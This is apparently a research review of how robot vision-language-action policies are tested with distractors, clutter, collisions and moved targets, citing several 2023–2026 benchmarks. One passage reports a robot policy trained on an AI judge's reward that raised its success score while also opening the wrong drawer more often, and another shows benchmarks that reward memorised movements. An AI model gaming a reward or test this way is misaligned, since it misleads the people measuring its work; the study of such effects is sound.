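Two objects on a table can be apart in more ways. Zhao and colleagues do not list all of Q-DEG's constraints, but Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) give a full repair program for scenes in which a person and a robot share a workspace, in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. They draw a square box around each object and use four yes-or-no variables for each pair to indicate whether one box is left of, right of, above or below the other. At least one must be true. Five objects form ten pairs, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million,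 ways to choose one relation per pair, though a solver can rule out most of them without trying them.

Requiring that the boxes around objects don't overlap is stricter than requiring a minimum straight-line distance between their centres. If each box is 15 cm wide, two objects whose centres are 11 cm apart in both directions fail the box test, but they would pass a 15 cm distance test because their centres are 15.6 cm apart in a straight line.

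A benchmark that repairs its scenes will also contain more of the tightest layouts its rules allow than one that redraws them. The program moves objects no further than necessary, so two objects that started too close usually end up exactly at the minimum distance, while redrawing spreads them over the whole permitted area.

A repaired scene satisfies the written constraints, but the robot may still be unable to solve it. To keep the search from favouring impossible scenes, Zhao and colleagues run the policy four times in each scene and set the failure rate to zero if all four attempts fail. This rule also loses some scenes that are possible but hard. A policy with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails all four attempts 66% of the time.

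The result also depends on the policy. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, π0.5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed in an average of 179 of about 800 scenes. π0-FAST, a variant of π0, had no such scenes. A scene that this check rejects for one policy may be a useful test for another.

### Comparing behaviour without a success check

Even in a solvable scene, someone has to define success for each kind of task. AI models can judge videos of the robot instead, but they make many mistakes. Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, doesn't need a success check. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then compares the two runs to see whether the output changed as expected.

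*Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tests five vision-language-action models against rules about how a robot's behaviour should change when its input changes. One rule is that adding an irrelevant object should leave the gripper's path roughly the same. Another is that moving the target should change the path by an amount related to how far the target moved.

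Valle and colleagues compare paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. For example, if the gripper moves straight to a can in the original scene but swings 15 cm to one side after the tester adds an object, the Fréchet distance between the two paths is 15 cm. The study used limits of 10, 20 and 30 cm, so this change exceeds only the 10 cm limit.

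For a target that moves by a distance ‖Δp‖, the path should change by an amount d_F such that

α‖Δp‖ ≤ d_F ≤ β‖Δp‖.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 2, and the target moves 6 cm along one side of the table and 8 cm along the other, a straight-line distance of 10 cm. The path should then change by 5 to 20 cm. If the policy repeats its old path, the change is close to zero and the test fails. This can reveal a memorised movement without any definition of task success. A change of 35 cm also fails, because it is too large for a 10 cm move.

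The overall number of violations is a poor measure of how often the policies misbehave, because Valle and colleagues set their three limits near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances from preliminary tests. For a rule that expects a small change, those limits alone would produce violation rates of about 80%, 50% and 20%. The actual rates across all five rules and 9,320 comparisons were 77%, 48% and 25%. Differences between the rules are more informative. Under the loosest limit, adding an object caused the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

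Some of those violations may be reasonable behaviour. The added object stood 10 cm from the target. If that is the distance between centres and both objects are soft-drink cans, the gap between them is 3.4 cm, and a careful policy might change its approach to avoid a collision. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random, so their path can vary even when the scene stays the same. Repeating unchanged scenes would show how much of the difference is due to chance, but Valle and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They describe a violation as a potential fault, which a person still has to interpret.

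The method finds problems that success checks miss. With the 20 cm limit, 1,991 comparisons broke a rule even though the success check recorded no failure. Experts who watched a sample of the videos saw unnecessary detours, unstable movements and collisions. In another 1,776 comparisons, the success check recorded a failure but the path broke no rule. A gripper can follow almost the same path as before and still miss the object by a centimetre, so comparing paths cannot replace a success check where one is available.

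## How distractors lead a policy to the wrong object

A policy can fail in a scene with distractors because it reaches for one of them, or because one hides the target or blocks the arm. Reaching for the wrong object accounts for much of the drop in success. How often this happens depends on how many distractors there are, how close they are to the target and how much they look like it.

### More distractors, fewer correct grasps

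The seven models that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2022 to 2024. Their scenes with a fixed number of distractors gave 700 episodes per task for each number from 0 to 4. In the pick-up task, the average success rate fell from 17.3% with no distractors to 8.3% with four. Correct grasps became rarer in all four tasks:

| Task | Correct grasps in 700 episodes, no distractors | Correct grasps in 700 episodes, four distractors |
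|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 199 | 107 |
| Move near | 196 | 152 |
| Put on | 137 | 78 |
| Put into | 152 | 65 |

In the pick-up task, about 121 of 700 episodes (17.3%) were full successes, or about 61% of those with a correct grasp. With four distractors, about 58 of 107 correct grasps (54%) led to a full success. Once a model had hold of the right object, it was almost as likely to finish the task as before, so most of the drop came from grasping the right object less often.

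The "move near" task is different because the robot must find two objects. With distractors present, correct grasps fell by less than a quarter, but success fell from 8.3% to either 1.1% or 2.3% (Wang and colleagues give both figures). Either way, most of the loss came after the grasp, when the robot had to find the second target among the same distractors. In the other two tasks, the models succeeded only about 1% of the time even without distractors, so success could hardly fall further.

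Wang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to locate the right object. A failed grasp could also mean that the gripper reached the right can and slipped, but distractors would rarely have got in its way if this experiment kept objects 15 cm apart, as their main one did. In one of their examples, RT-1-X, an early VLA from Google DeepMind, correctly picked up a Pepsi can when it stood alone. When a 7UP can and a Red Bull can were also on the table, it picked up the 7UP.

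### Measuring clutter from two views

Rasouli and colleagues tested stronger policies with up to 12 distractors. All five did worse in the 6,000 cluttered scenes than in the simulator's original ones:

| Policy | Success in original scenes | Success with 1 to 12 distractors | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 35% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 34% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 59% |
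| OpenVLA | 53.3% | 26.2% | 51% |
| Octo | 17.3% | 11.7% | 32% |

OpenVLA and Octo ran only some of the six tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable with the others.

The number of distractors is a crude measure of clutter, since three bright objects around the target may interfere more than ten dull ones in a corner. Rasouli and colleagues therefore used feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision. It measures how much colour, contrast and edge direction vary within each part of an image, at several scales. The score is high where these vary so much that almost any new object would blend in, and low on a plain tabletop, where a new object would stand out.

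A score from a single image misses objects hidden behind others and gives little information about how much room the gripper has. Rasouli and colleagues therefore compute the score twice, once from the robot's camera and once from directly above, and combine the results. If a tall box hides a row of cans from the robot's camera, the cans still raise the overhead score.

They then sorted the scenes into groups by score and sampled equally from each group, so that the test would include enough very sparse and very crowded scenes. π0's 47.0% success rate is therefore an average over an even mix of clutter levels, and it would differ in a kitchen whose tables are mostly sparse or mostly crowded.

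Success generally fell as the clutter score rose. π0 and CogACT declined at first, held roughly steady at medium clutter and declined again in the most crowded scenes. SpatialVLA dropped quickly and reached its lowest point by the middle of the range.

The score does not depend on the instruction. A table with a 7UP can, a green apple and a banana gets the same score whether the robot has to pick up the can or the banana, although the policy is probably more likely to pick up the apple by mistake when the target is the can. The score can therefore predict how hard a set of scenes is on average, but not which object will mislead the policy.

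When Rasouli and colleagues grouped the scenes by number of distractors instead, success fell until there were about five and then stayed level. If each distractor had its own chance of attracting the gripper, we would expect success to keep falling. For example, if π0 started at 71% and lost 8% of its remaining successes with each added distractor, it would reach 47% after five distractors and 26% after twelve.

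The placement rules may explain the levelling off. The program keeps the space immediately around the target free and limits how much of the target the distractors can hide. This leaves room for only a few distractors close to the target, so later ones mostly end up further away, where they may matter less. Rasouli and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Each failed episode is counted only at the stage where it failed: the gripper never reached the target, it reached the target but failed to grasp it, or something went wrong after the grasp. CogACT was better than the other policies at reaching the right object but worse at grasping it. π0 was better at grasping but more often failed afterwards. Two policies with nearly the same success rate can therefore need different improvements.

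When the gripper never reached the target, Rasouli and colleagues also recorded how close it came. CogACT usually got close, while π0 sometimes stayed more than half a metre away. A gripper that never comes within 50 cm of the target was probably heading for something else, whereas a 2 cm miss probably means it was aiming at the right object. In one scene, the robot grasped a screwdriver instead of a spoon. Other failures are harder to classify, such as when a gripper passed over the correct can without reaching for it.

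A smaller experiment on a real robot arm produced similar mistakes. Rasouli and colleagues trained π0 on 42 demonstrations of each of four skills, all without distractors, and tested it in 216 scenes with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors. π0 succeeded in 47% of the scenes overall, and less often as the clutter score rose. A single distractor sometimes made it choose the wrong object. They split the scenes into eight groups by clutter score, averaging 27 scenes each, so a difference of ten percentage points between neighbouring groups could easily be chance.

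### Distractors close to the target

In the crowded scenes of MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, Guru and colleagues counted the distractors within a small radius of the target. They tested five policies in simulated rooms that none of the policies had trained on. Average success at picking up a surrounded target ranged from 2.8% for π0 to 18.0% for DreamZero. Every policy succeeded less than half as often with five or more nearby distractors as with none, and success fell almost continuously as the number of nearby distractors rose.

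To find out why, Guru and colleagues watched 611 episodes from π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2 and labelled each one:

| Outcome | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper touched no object | 177 | 29% |
| Gripper touched the target but failed to grasp it | 159 | 26% |
| Gripper touched or grasped a wrong object | 157 | 26% |
| Success | 92 | 15% |
| Gripper hit clutter on the way to the target | 26 | 4% |

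Choosing the wrong object increased more with clutter than any other failure, though it was not the most common failure overall. When Guru and colleagues compared scenes with at most one nearby object to scenes with more, the rise in wrong-object episodes accounted for almost all of the drop in success. The policies often missed the target or failed to reach for anything even in sparse scenes, so those failures are weaker evidence of how distractors affect the policies.

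The "wrong object" label covers any contact with another object, even without a grasp, and accidental contact is more likely in a crowded scene. Guru and colleagues had a separate label for a gripper that collides with clutter on its way to the right object, but applying it requires judging where the gripper was heading. Some of the increase in wrong-object episodes could therefore be collisions. Nearby objects also hide the target more often, so a policy may grasp a neighbour because the target is poorly visible rather than because it confuses the two.

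The policies tended to succeed in the same scenes. π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2 all succeeded in 38 of the 1,000 scenes, compared with about five if their successes had been independent. Guru and colleagues suspect that the cause is DROID, the dataset used in the final training of all the policies. Only about 17% of the DROID episodes they sampled had four or more objects near the target.

The modular planner TiPToP is evidence that training data only partly explains these failures. Nobody fine-tuned it on DROID, and it succeeded nearly twice as often as the best policy, but its success also fell considerably with clutter. Crowding makes it harder both to find the target and to plan a path to it.

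### Distractors that resemble the target

Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of similarity between distractors and target, although one would expect a policy to confuse objects that look alike. They compared success in scenes where the distractors resembled the target with success in scenes where they did not. The p-values for the four tasks were between 0.44 and 0.66, so differences this large could easily have arisen by chance. Their similar objects were drink cans of different brands and cubes of different colours, which share a shape but differ in colour or printed design.

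Kabir, He and colleagues (2026), in *WorldAug*, varied colour and shape separately on a real robot. They trained π0.5 on 480 demonstrations of picking up coloured blocks and putting them on a mat, many of them with distractors on the table. They then ran 432 test episodes in which all the distractors had either the target's colour or its shape, but not both:

| Test scene | Success with same-shape distractors | Success with same-colour distractors |
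|---|---|---|
| One distractor, target near a familiar position | 92.86% | 85.71% |
| Six distractors, target near a familiar position | 77.78% | 20.83% |
| Six distractors, target anywhere in the workspace | 72.22% | 16.67% |

Each combination of distractor type, number and target placement had 27 episodes on average, so the sampling error is up to about ten percentage points. The difference between 92.86% and 85.71% could be chance, but the difference between 77.78% and 20.83% is far too large to be explained by chance.

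A policy that recognised only colour and chose at random among the blocks of the right colour would choose correctly half the time with one same-colour distractor and one time in seven, or 14%, with six. π0.5 did much better than this with one distractor, so it must have used shape as well. With six distractors, it did only slightly better than the colour-only policy would.

The collapse is also steeper than it would be if each added distractor were just one more block to choose from. A success rate of 85.71% with one distractor corresponds to choosing the target six times out of seven. If the policy kept the same 6-to-1 preference for the target over each additional distractor, it would still succeed half the time with six. General crowding can't explain the rest of the drop, because success was still 78% with six same-shape distractors. Several blocks of the target's colour seem to have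 made the policy less able to use shape to identify the target.

The colour of the distractors mattered more than their number. The same policy succeeded in 66.67% of episodes with all 11 other blocks from the collection on the table, one to three of which had the target's colour. It succeeded far less often with six distractors that all had the target's colour.

Each target in the 12-block collection has at most three other blocks of its colour and at most three of its shape. Kabir and colleagues must have used duplicates or additional objects to reach six, but do not describe them. If these objects were unfamiliar, they may have made the test harder for reasons besides colour.

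The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear:

- Cans of different brands and cubes of different colours are close to Kabir and colleagues' same-shape distractors, which had only a mild effect on π0.5.
- Wang and colleagues drew at most four distractors at random, so few of their scenes can have contained several that resembled the target. In Kabir and colleagues' results, even the effect of colour was small with a single distractor.
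- The older models failed most of the time anyway. A policy that succeeds in 17% of scenes without distractors can't lose 65 percentage points, and small differences are hard to detect when there are few successes to compare.

The lack of a significant result in VLATest is therefore weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter. But the strong effect of colour was found in only one policy, trained on plain blocks, and other policies may rely on different features. RT-1-X mistook a 7UP can for a Pepsi can, which has the same shape but a different colour. A screwdriver and a spoon share little besides being long and thin.

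In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) compared look-alikes with random objects in simulation. They tested π0 and GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, with 0 to 18 distractors and 200 episodes per condition. For the task of putting a spoon on a towel, the look-alikes included forks and spatulas. Success fell steeply as the number of look-alikes increased, and with 18 of them π0 succeeded in 43.0% of episodes.

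They also tested π0 with distractors of the same category as the target, such as spoons of other colours. The effect depended on how the instruction described the target. For "put green spoon on towel", success fell from 86% with no distractors to 75% with four. For "put spoon with green handle on towel", it fell from 85% to 57%. With 200 episodes each, the 18-point difference at four distractors is too large to be chance. Success rates were almost the same without distractors, so the longer description caused problems mainly when the policy needed it to tell objects apart.

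Distractors do not always reduce success. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, both policies did slightly better with a moderate number of distractors than with none, then worse as more were added. Song and colleagues suggest that a table with several objects looks more like the training scenes than an almost empty one does.

A policy may also grasp a look-alike when the target is missing. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a red block replaced the red apple that the robot was supposed to pack. π0.5 correctly left the block alone in 85% of trials, but the other policies often grasped it.

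π0.5 lost this advantage on a cluttered desk. In that task, the robot had to clear away rubbish such as crumpled napkins and leave useful items alone. When the objects were in positions that the policies had not seen in training, all three policies directed a substantial share of their grasps at the wrong things, such as a computer mouse. Colour also seemed to guide π0.5 on a real robot, where it grasped a lemon correctly in ordinary scenes but failed when the lemon was missing and a distractor was present.

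Low image resolution may be one reason colour matters so much. π0.5 shrinks each camera image to fit within 224 × 224 pixels. If the image covers one metre of table from side to side, a soft-drink can is about 15 pixels wide. At that size its colour is still clear, but most of the label's print is illegible and the edges that distinguish small objects are blurred.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* includes a related test in which a vision-language model answered questions about where objects are in still images. The model, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained partly on robot data, scored 29.5% when it received several detailed views of each image and 7.5% when it received a single 224 × 224 image. But this does not prove that sharper images would fix robot policies. In Guru and colleagues' tests, MolmoAct2 received 640 × 480 images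 and still lost more than half of its successes with five or more nearby distractors.

Sometimes a policy chooses the wrong object even though the alternatives look quite different. In a test with one red and one blue object, GR00T-N1.6 grasped the one named in the instruction in 5% of trials, whereas a policy that could not tell the objects apart would be right about half the time. The researchers concluded that the word "red" triggered a downward movement learned in training, whether or not the red object was there.

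### Separating the choice of object from the grasp

A success rate depends on both choosing the right object and handling it. *Veo-Act* (2026) scores these abilities separately. An episode passes the first test if the robot reaches the correct object before any wrong one, and counts as a success only if the robot also completes the task. The first test is strict, because a policy that touches a distractor and then corrects itself still fails. If 60% of episodes pass the first test and 30% succeed, the robot completed the task in half of the episodes in which it chose correctly.

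A rising success rate can hide a growing number of wrong choices unless they are counted separately. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using an AI model's judgement of camera images as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the simulator's own measure of task completion served as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

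The clearest way to separate the two abilities is to tell the robot where the target is. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built small policies that receive a point in space, marking where the gripper should make contact with the object, instead of a written instruction. In training, a program finds the moment when the gripper stops closing around the object and uses the gripper's position at that moment as the contact point for all earlier images in the demonstration.

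At test time, a person can click on the target in the first camera image, or a vision-language model can select it based on the instruction. A depth measurement turns the selected pixel into a point in space. The robot then uses its joint positions to track that point as the camera moves with the gripper. The policy no longer has to choose an object, but it still has to work out how to approach and grasp it.

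Cui and colleagues tested this policy in simulated pick-up scenes with up to four distractors. When the simulator supplied the target's true location, success stayed about the same however many distractors there were. When vision-language models supplied the location, success fell as distractors were added, and the robot picked up more wrong objects. The same policy moved the gripper in both cases, so the extra failures must have come from the locations the vision-language models chose.

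π0.5 also picked up more wrong objects as the number of distractors grew. This comparison is less direct, because π0.5 controlled a different simulated robot and had different training. Cui and colleagues also report each system's success relative to its own rate without distractors, which makes the absolute losses hard to compare. In their general pick-up test in the same simulator, the contact-point policy succeeded in 79.9% of episodes and π0.5 in 20.9%. Losing a fifth of its successes would cost the first about 16 percentage points and the second about 4.

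Vision-language models can sometimes choose the target well. On a real robot, the contact-point policy succeeded in 81% of pick-up attempts when Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 supplied the point and in 83% when a person did. The policy's results were stable when it was given the true location, but only scenes with at most four distractors were tested. It could still grasp an object in that light clutter, but in a tightly packed scene the gripper may not have room to reach even a correctly chosen target.

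## Distractors as physical obstacles

A policy that has chosen the right object may still hit something on the way to it. VLATest spaces objects widely, so it mostly doesn't test for these collisions, and ordinary success rates don't measure them. Several newer benchmarks put distractors in the robot's way on purpose and record collisions separately from success.

### Placing obstacles in the robot's path

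*RoboPRO* has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four simulated rooms: an office, a study and two kitchens. Its generator takes a demonstration that completes the task and finds the volume that the movement sweeps through. It places obstacles at random inside that volume, at least 5 cm apart, using 6 to 15 of them in the cluttered tests. About 30% of the obstacles are short (staplers, calculators, tissue boxes) and 70% are tall (bottles, plant pots, trophies). A gripper can often pass over a stapler but usually has to go around a bottle, so the mix favours obstacles that force a detour.

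RoboPRO puts all six distractors in the robot's path. Scattering them over the whole table would block the robot far less often. Suppose the robot's movement passes over a 40 × 15 cm strip, an eighth of the area of an 80 × 60 cm table. If a program placed six distractors uniformly at random and ignored spacing, an average of 0.75 would land in the strip, and 45% of scenes would have none there.

Some of these scenes might be impossible to solve without a collision. RoboPRO's developers used an obstacle-avoiding motion planner to produce 100 demonstrations per task in cluttered scenes, so many layouts of this kind have a collision-free solution. They do not describe running the planner on the test scenes.

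The study trained all three policies (π0, π0.5 and X-VLA) on these demonstrations and on 100 per task from scenes without distractors. The results therefore apply to policies already trained on cluttered scenes. A version of π0.5 trained only on clean scenes did far worse.

### What counts as a collision

For episode i, let Gᵢ be 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let Cᵢ be 1 if a collision occurs and 0 otherwise. Over N episodes, the success rate (SR), collision rate (CR) and hard success rate (HSR) are

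SR = (1/N) Σ Gᵢ,

CR = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ,

HSR = (1/N) Σ Gᵢ(1 − Cᵢ).

SR − HSR is the share of episodes that succeed with a collision. Subtracting this share from CR gives the share that fail with a collision.

RoboPRO records a collision (Cᵢ = 1) if any non-target object moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6°). It also records one if the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli and colleagues count any contact with a distractor, but not pushing against furniture. Brushing a can and moving it 2 mm is therefore a collision under their rule but not under RoboPRO's.

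Neither rule measures how bad a collision is. Pushing a bottle 1.5 cm and sweeping it off the table both set Cᵢ to 1.

### Success and collisions in RoboPRO

Clutter lowered hard success more than ordinary success for all three policies:

| Policy | Scenes | Success | Hard success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Clean | 70% | 66% | 12% |
| π0.5 | Cluttered | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| π0 | Clean | 60% | 56% | 15% |
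| π0 | Cluttered | 47% | 33% | 45% |
| X-VLA | Clean | 50% | 47% | 9% |
| X-VLA | Cluttered | 40% | 28% | 39% |

Each row covers 1,600 episodes, so the standard error is about one percentage point. For π0.5, 6% of successful episodes in clean scenes included a collision, compared with 21% in cluttered scenes.

The extra collisions were with loose objects. The share of episodes in which π0.5 disturbed an object rose from 3% to 27%, while the share with a hard push against furniture barely changed, from 9% to 8%. In cluttered episodes, π0.5's ordinary success rate was similar in both kitchens, at 65% in the larger one, which has a refrigerator and deep cabinets, and 63% in the smaller one. Its hard success rate was lower in the larger kitchen, at 39% compared with 56%.

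Only failures with a collision became more common in clutter. For π0.5, they rose from 8% of episodes in clean scenes to 19% in cluttered ones, while failures without a collision went from 22% to 20%. The other two policies show the same pattern.

This does not prove that obstacles blocked the arm. A robot that picks up the wrong object also moves it more than 1 cm, so RoboPRO records a collision. RoboPRO's failures with collisions can therefore include wrong-object choices, which Guru and colleagues found explain most of the drop in their cluttered scenes. A robot that is already failing may also keep moving until time runs out, which gives it more time to hit something.

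### More obstacles and longer tasks

Adding six distractors, the smallest number tested, caused most of the harm. Compared with clean scenes, hard success fell by 16 percentage points for π0.5 and 21 for X-VLA, and collisions roughly tripled. From six to fifteen distractors, success and hard success changed little, while collisions rose slowly to 37% for π0.5 and 38% for X-VLA.

If each obstacle added an independent risk of collision, and six obstacles raised π0.5's collision rate from 12% to 30%, fifteen would raise it to about 50%. The actual rise was slower, perhaps because a detour around the first few obstacles also avoids many of the others. The policies had also trained on the same range of densities. RoboPRO has no scenes with one to five distractors, so it is unclear whether a single bottle in the path would cause most of the increase in collisions. Each density has only 160 episodes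 per policy, so differences of a few points between neighbouring densities could be chance.

RoboPRO also compares 60 tasks that need a single skill with 20 that chain two to four skills, such as opening a cabinet, taking something out and closing it. Averaged over clean and cluttered scenes, π0.5's success rate was 21 percentage points lower on the chained tasks, and its collision rate rose from 19% to 32%. The share of all episodes that succeeded with a collision stayed at 9%, while the share that failed with a collision rose from 10% to 23%.

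π0.5 collided more often in chained tasks partly because it failed more often. The overall averages imply that it succeeded in about 71% of the single-skill episodes and 50% of the chained ones. About a third of its failures in single-skill tasks included a collision. At that rate, the additional failures in chained tasks would explain roughly half of the increase in collisions. The rest came from failures being more likely to include a collision in chained tasks. Successes were also somewhat more likely to include one. Successful episodes with a collision made up 9% of all episodes in both kinds of task, which is 13% of the successes in single-skill tasks but 18% in chained ones.

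### Why π0's hard success ranges from 9% to 33%

π0 succeeded in 47% of cluttered episodes in RoboPRO, in the *Distracted Robot* simulations and in that study's real-robot test. How often it collided varied a great deal:

| Outcome for π0 | RoboPRO, cluttered | *Distracted Robot*, simulated | *Distracted Robot*, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without collision | 33% | 9.3% | 33% |
| Success with collision | 14% | 37.7% | 14% |
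| Failure with collision | 31% | 46.3% | 24% |
| Failure without collision | 22% | 6.7% | 29% |
| All collisions | 45% | 84.0% | 38% |

In principle, the different definitions of hard success could account for the whole gap between the two simulations. RoboPRO still counts a success as hard if the gripper lightly touches a distractor, but *Distracted Robot* does not. If about 72% of π0's hard successes in RoboPRO included such a touch, disqualifying episodes with any contact would reduce its hard success rate there from 33% to 9.3%. Scoring the same episodes under both definitions would settle the question, but neither study does this.

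The real-robot results suggest that the definitions are only part of the explanation. Rasouli and colleagues describe no separate collision rule for the real robot, yet its hard success rate was 33%. One-sixth of the real scenes had no distractors, but even if every collision occurred in the other scenes, the collision rate in those would be only 46%. The comparison is imperfect because a person may miss a light touch that a simulator records, and the real robot had a larger workspace.

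Training probably explains part of the gap too. RoboPRO's policies were trained on collision-free demonstrations in clutter, while the simulated policies in *Distracted Robot* had no such training in those scenes. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this kind of training. π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes without any training on the benchmark's tasks, and in 60.3% after training on demonstrations without obstacles. After training on the benchmark's collision-free demonstrations, it collided in 2.7% of episodes where the obstacles were familiar, stationary and on a table, and in 10.0% of episodes in a harder set of tasks, where it had to avoid a human hand holding an object.

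Policies without avoidance training also collide often in other simulators. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu et al., 2026) tested π0.5 on picking up a cube. The policy succeeded in 71.7% of episodes without obstacles. With stationary obstacles, collision-free success fell to 3.3% and the robot collided in 87.8% of episodes. Further training on obstacle avoidance halved the collision rate in this task but did not lower it in a cube-stacking task.

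### Whether collisions cause failures

When a robot hits a distractor and fails its task, the collision may have caused the failure, or the attempt might have failed anyway. The best evidence comes from an experiment that prevents collisions while leaving the policy unchanged. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added everyday objects to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target or in the robot's path. They ran 50 episodes for each task and placement, 1,600 in total, and did not end an episode when a collision occurred.

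π0.5 succeeded in 57.8% of these episodes, but only 17.1% of all episodes were free of collisions. Hard success can therefore be no higher than 17.1%, which means that at least 70% of the successes included a collision.

Hu and colleagues then added a safety layer that corrects the policy's movements. A vision-language model names the object most likely to get in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The program encloses that object and the gripper in ellipsoids. At each step, it looks for the movement closest to the policy's own that satisfies

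dh/dt ≥ −10h,

where h is the gap between the two ellipsoids. With a gap of 5 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 50 cm per second. At 1 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at zero the gripper may come no closer.

With this layer, the share of collision-free episodes rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and the success rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. The policy and test scenes were unchanged, so collisions must have caused some of the original failures. In some episodes, for example, the robot had knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target.

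Avoiding collisions can also lower task success. In the suite with the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the safety layer. Hu and colleagues explain that the corrections can push the robot into positions that were rare in its training, such as higher above the table, and the policy may not recover from them. The layer also does not prevent every collision. It sometimes gets the obstacle's position wrong, and it protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

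In LIBERO-Safety, most failures happen without a collision. Any forbidden contact ends the episode as a failure, so the benchmark's success rate is already a hard success rate. Training on avoidance had nearly eliminated collisions in tasks with familiar tabletop obstacles. π0.5 collided in 2.7% of these episodes and succeeded in 58.0%, so about 39% failed in some other way. Cui and colleagues saw robots stop, hesitate until time ran out, or move the arm into a position from which it could not continue. Others grasped a similar-looking object without hitting anything.

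Cui and colleagues also varied the object layout in these scenes. The success rate barely changed, falling from 58.0% to 56.3%, while the collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. At the benchmark's usual 150 episodes per condition, this is a rise from about four collisions to about nine, which could be due to chance.

### Whether more capable policies collide less

In RoboPRO's cluttered scenes, π0.5 had both the highest success rate and the lowest collision rate. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across four policies and 66 simulated scenarios. The safety violations it counts include excessive force and too little clearance, but also hazards such as heat and doing steps in the wrong order. For OpenVLA-OFT, the most successful of the four, 12.5% of successes and 29% of failures included a violation. For ACT, the least successful, the figures were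 37.5% and 54%, so caution does not explain its lower success rate.

The results in *Distracted Robot* do not fit this pattern. CogACT had the highest success rate of the five policies and also the highest collision rate, 87.2%. SpatialVLA succeeded half as often but collided in only 68.4% of episodes. Their hard success rates were nearly the same, at 10.2% and 8.4%. A policy with a higher success rate is therefore not necessarily safer, even within a single benchmark.

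### Scoring harm instead of contact

Some contact is harmless or even necessary. A robot that takes something off a bed may touch the mattress, and in a crowded cupboard it may have to push one object aside to reach another. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, therefore propose scoring the consequences of the robot's actions. They count a violation if a supporting object, such as a chopping board, falls or moves more than 10 cm, ten times RoboPRO's limit. They also count one if the robot drops a fragile target or puts a bottle down on its side.

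Rasouli and colleagues tested the two leading policies from a 2025 competition on 20 simulated household tasks. The standard score is the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot achieves. The winning policy averaged 25.6%, which fell to 23.9% when they removed credit for sub-goals whose target objects it had mishandled. The policy mishandled a target object at least once in 17 of the 20 tasks, but the penalty was small, mainly because it had achieved few sub-goals and there was little credit to remove.

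A second version of the score adds a sub-goal for each supporting object that the robot leaves undisturbed. This captures more of the damage, but it also rewards a robot for doing nothing. In the cabbage-cooking task, a robot that never moved would score 56%. The winning policy achieved none of the original sub-goals, disturbed an average of 1.5 supporting objects per attempt, and scored 39%.

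## Moved targets and memorised positions

A robot can pick up a can of soup without looking for it if the can is always in the same place, as the target is in six of LIBERO-Object's ten tasks. In those six, Ide and colleagues found that the target's test position is within 0.7 mm of one in the training demonstrations. A policy can learn to reproduce these demonstrations either by finding the target in the image and steering towards it, or by recognising the task and repeating the movement that goes with it. Both methods get the same score in LIBERO's standard test, and their scores differ only when someone moves the target.

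A policy could repeat the same movement and still use its cameras. It could track its own arm in the images, steer to the usual spot and correct the last centimetre or two with its wrist camera. Fei and colleagues found that success fell almost to zero when they replaced all camera images with black frames, so the policies depend on vision. When they blacked out only the camera that overlooks the table, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes.

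### What a fixed movement can achieve

Each LIBERO task file specifies a region in which the target should start. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, compared these regions with the starting scenes that come with the benchmark:

| Suite | Side of specified region (average) | Spread of saved target positions | Placement radius of target (average) |
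|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 5.0 cm | 0.0–1.9 cm | 0.30 cm |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 2.0 cm | 2.9 cm (average) | 2.15 cm |
| LIBERO-Goal | 2.0 cm | 3.0 cm (average) | 1.48 cm |
| LIBERO-Long | 5.0 cm | 4.9 cm (average) | 3.10 cm |

Only LIBERO-Object leaves most of its regions unused. This looks like a mistake in generating the scenes, since LIBERO-Long specifies regions of the same size and fills them.

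The placement radius is the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's saved starting positions:

R = min over c of max over s of ‖x(s) − c‖,

where x(s) is the object's position in scene s and c can be any point on the table. For example, if a can starts at (0, 0), (2, 0) or (1, 1), in centimetres, the best single point to aim at is (1, 0), which is exactly 1 cm from all three, so R is 1 cm. If a grasp still works when the gripper is off by R, a robot that always aims at c will succeed as often as one that locates the can each time.

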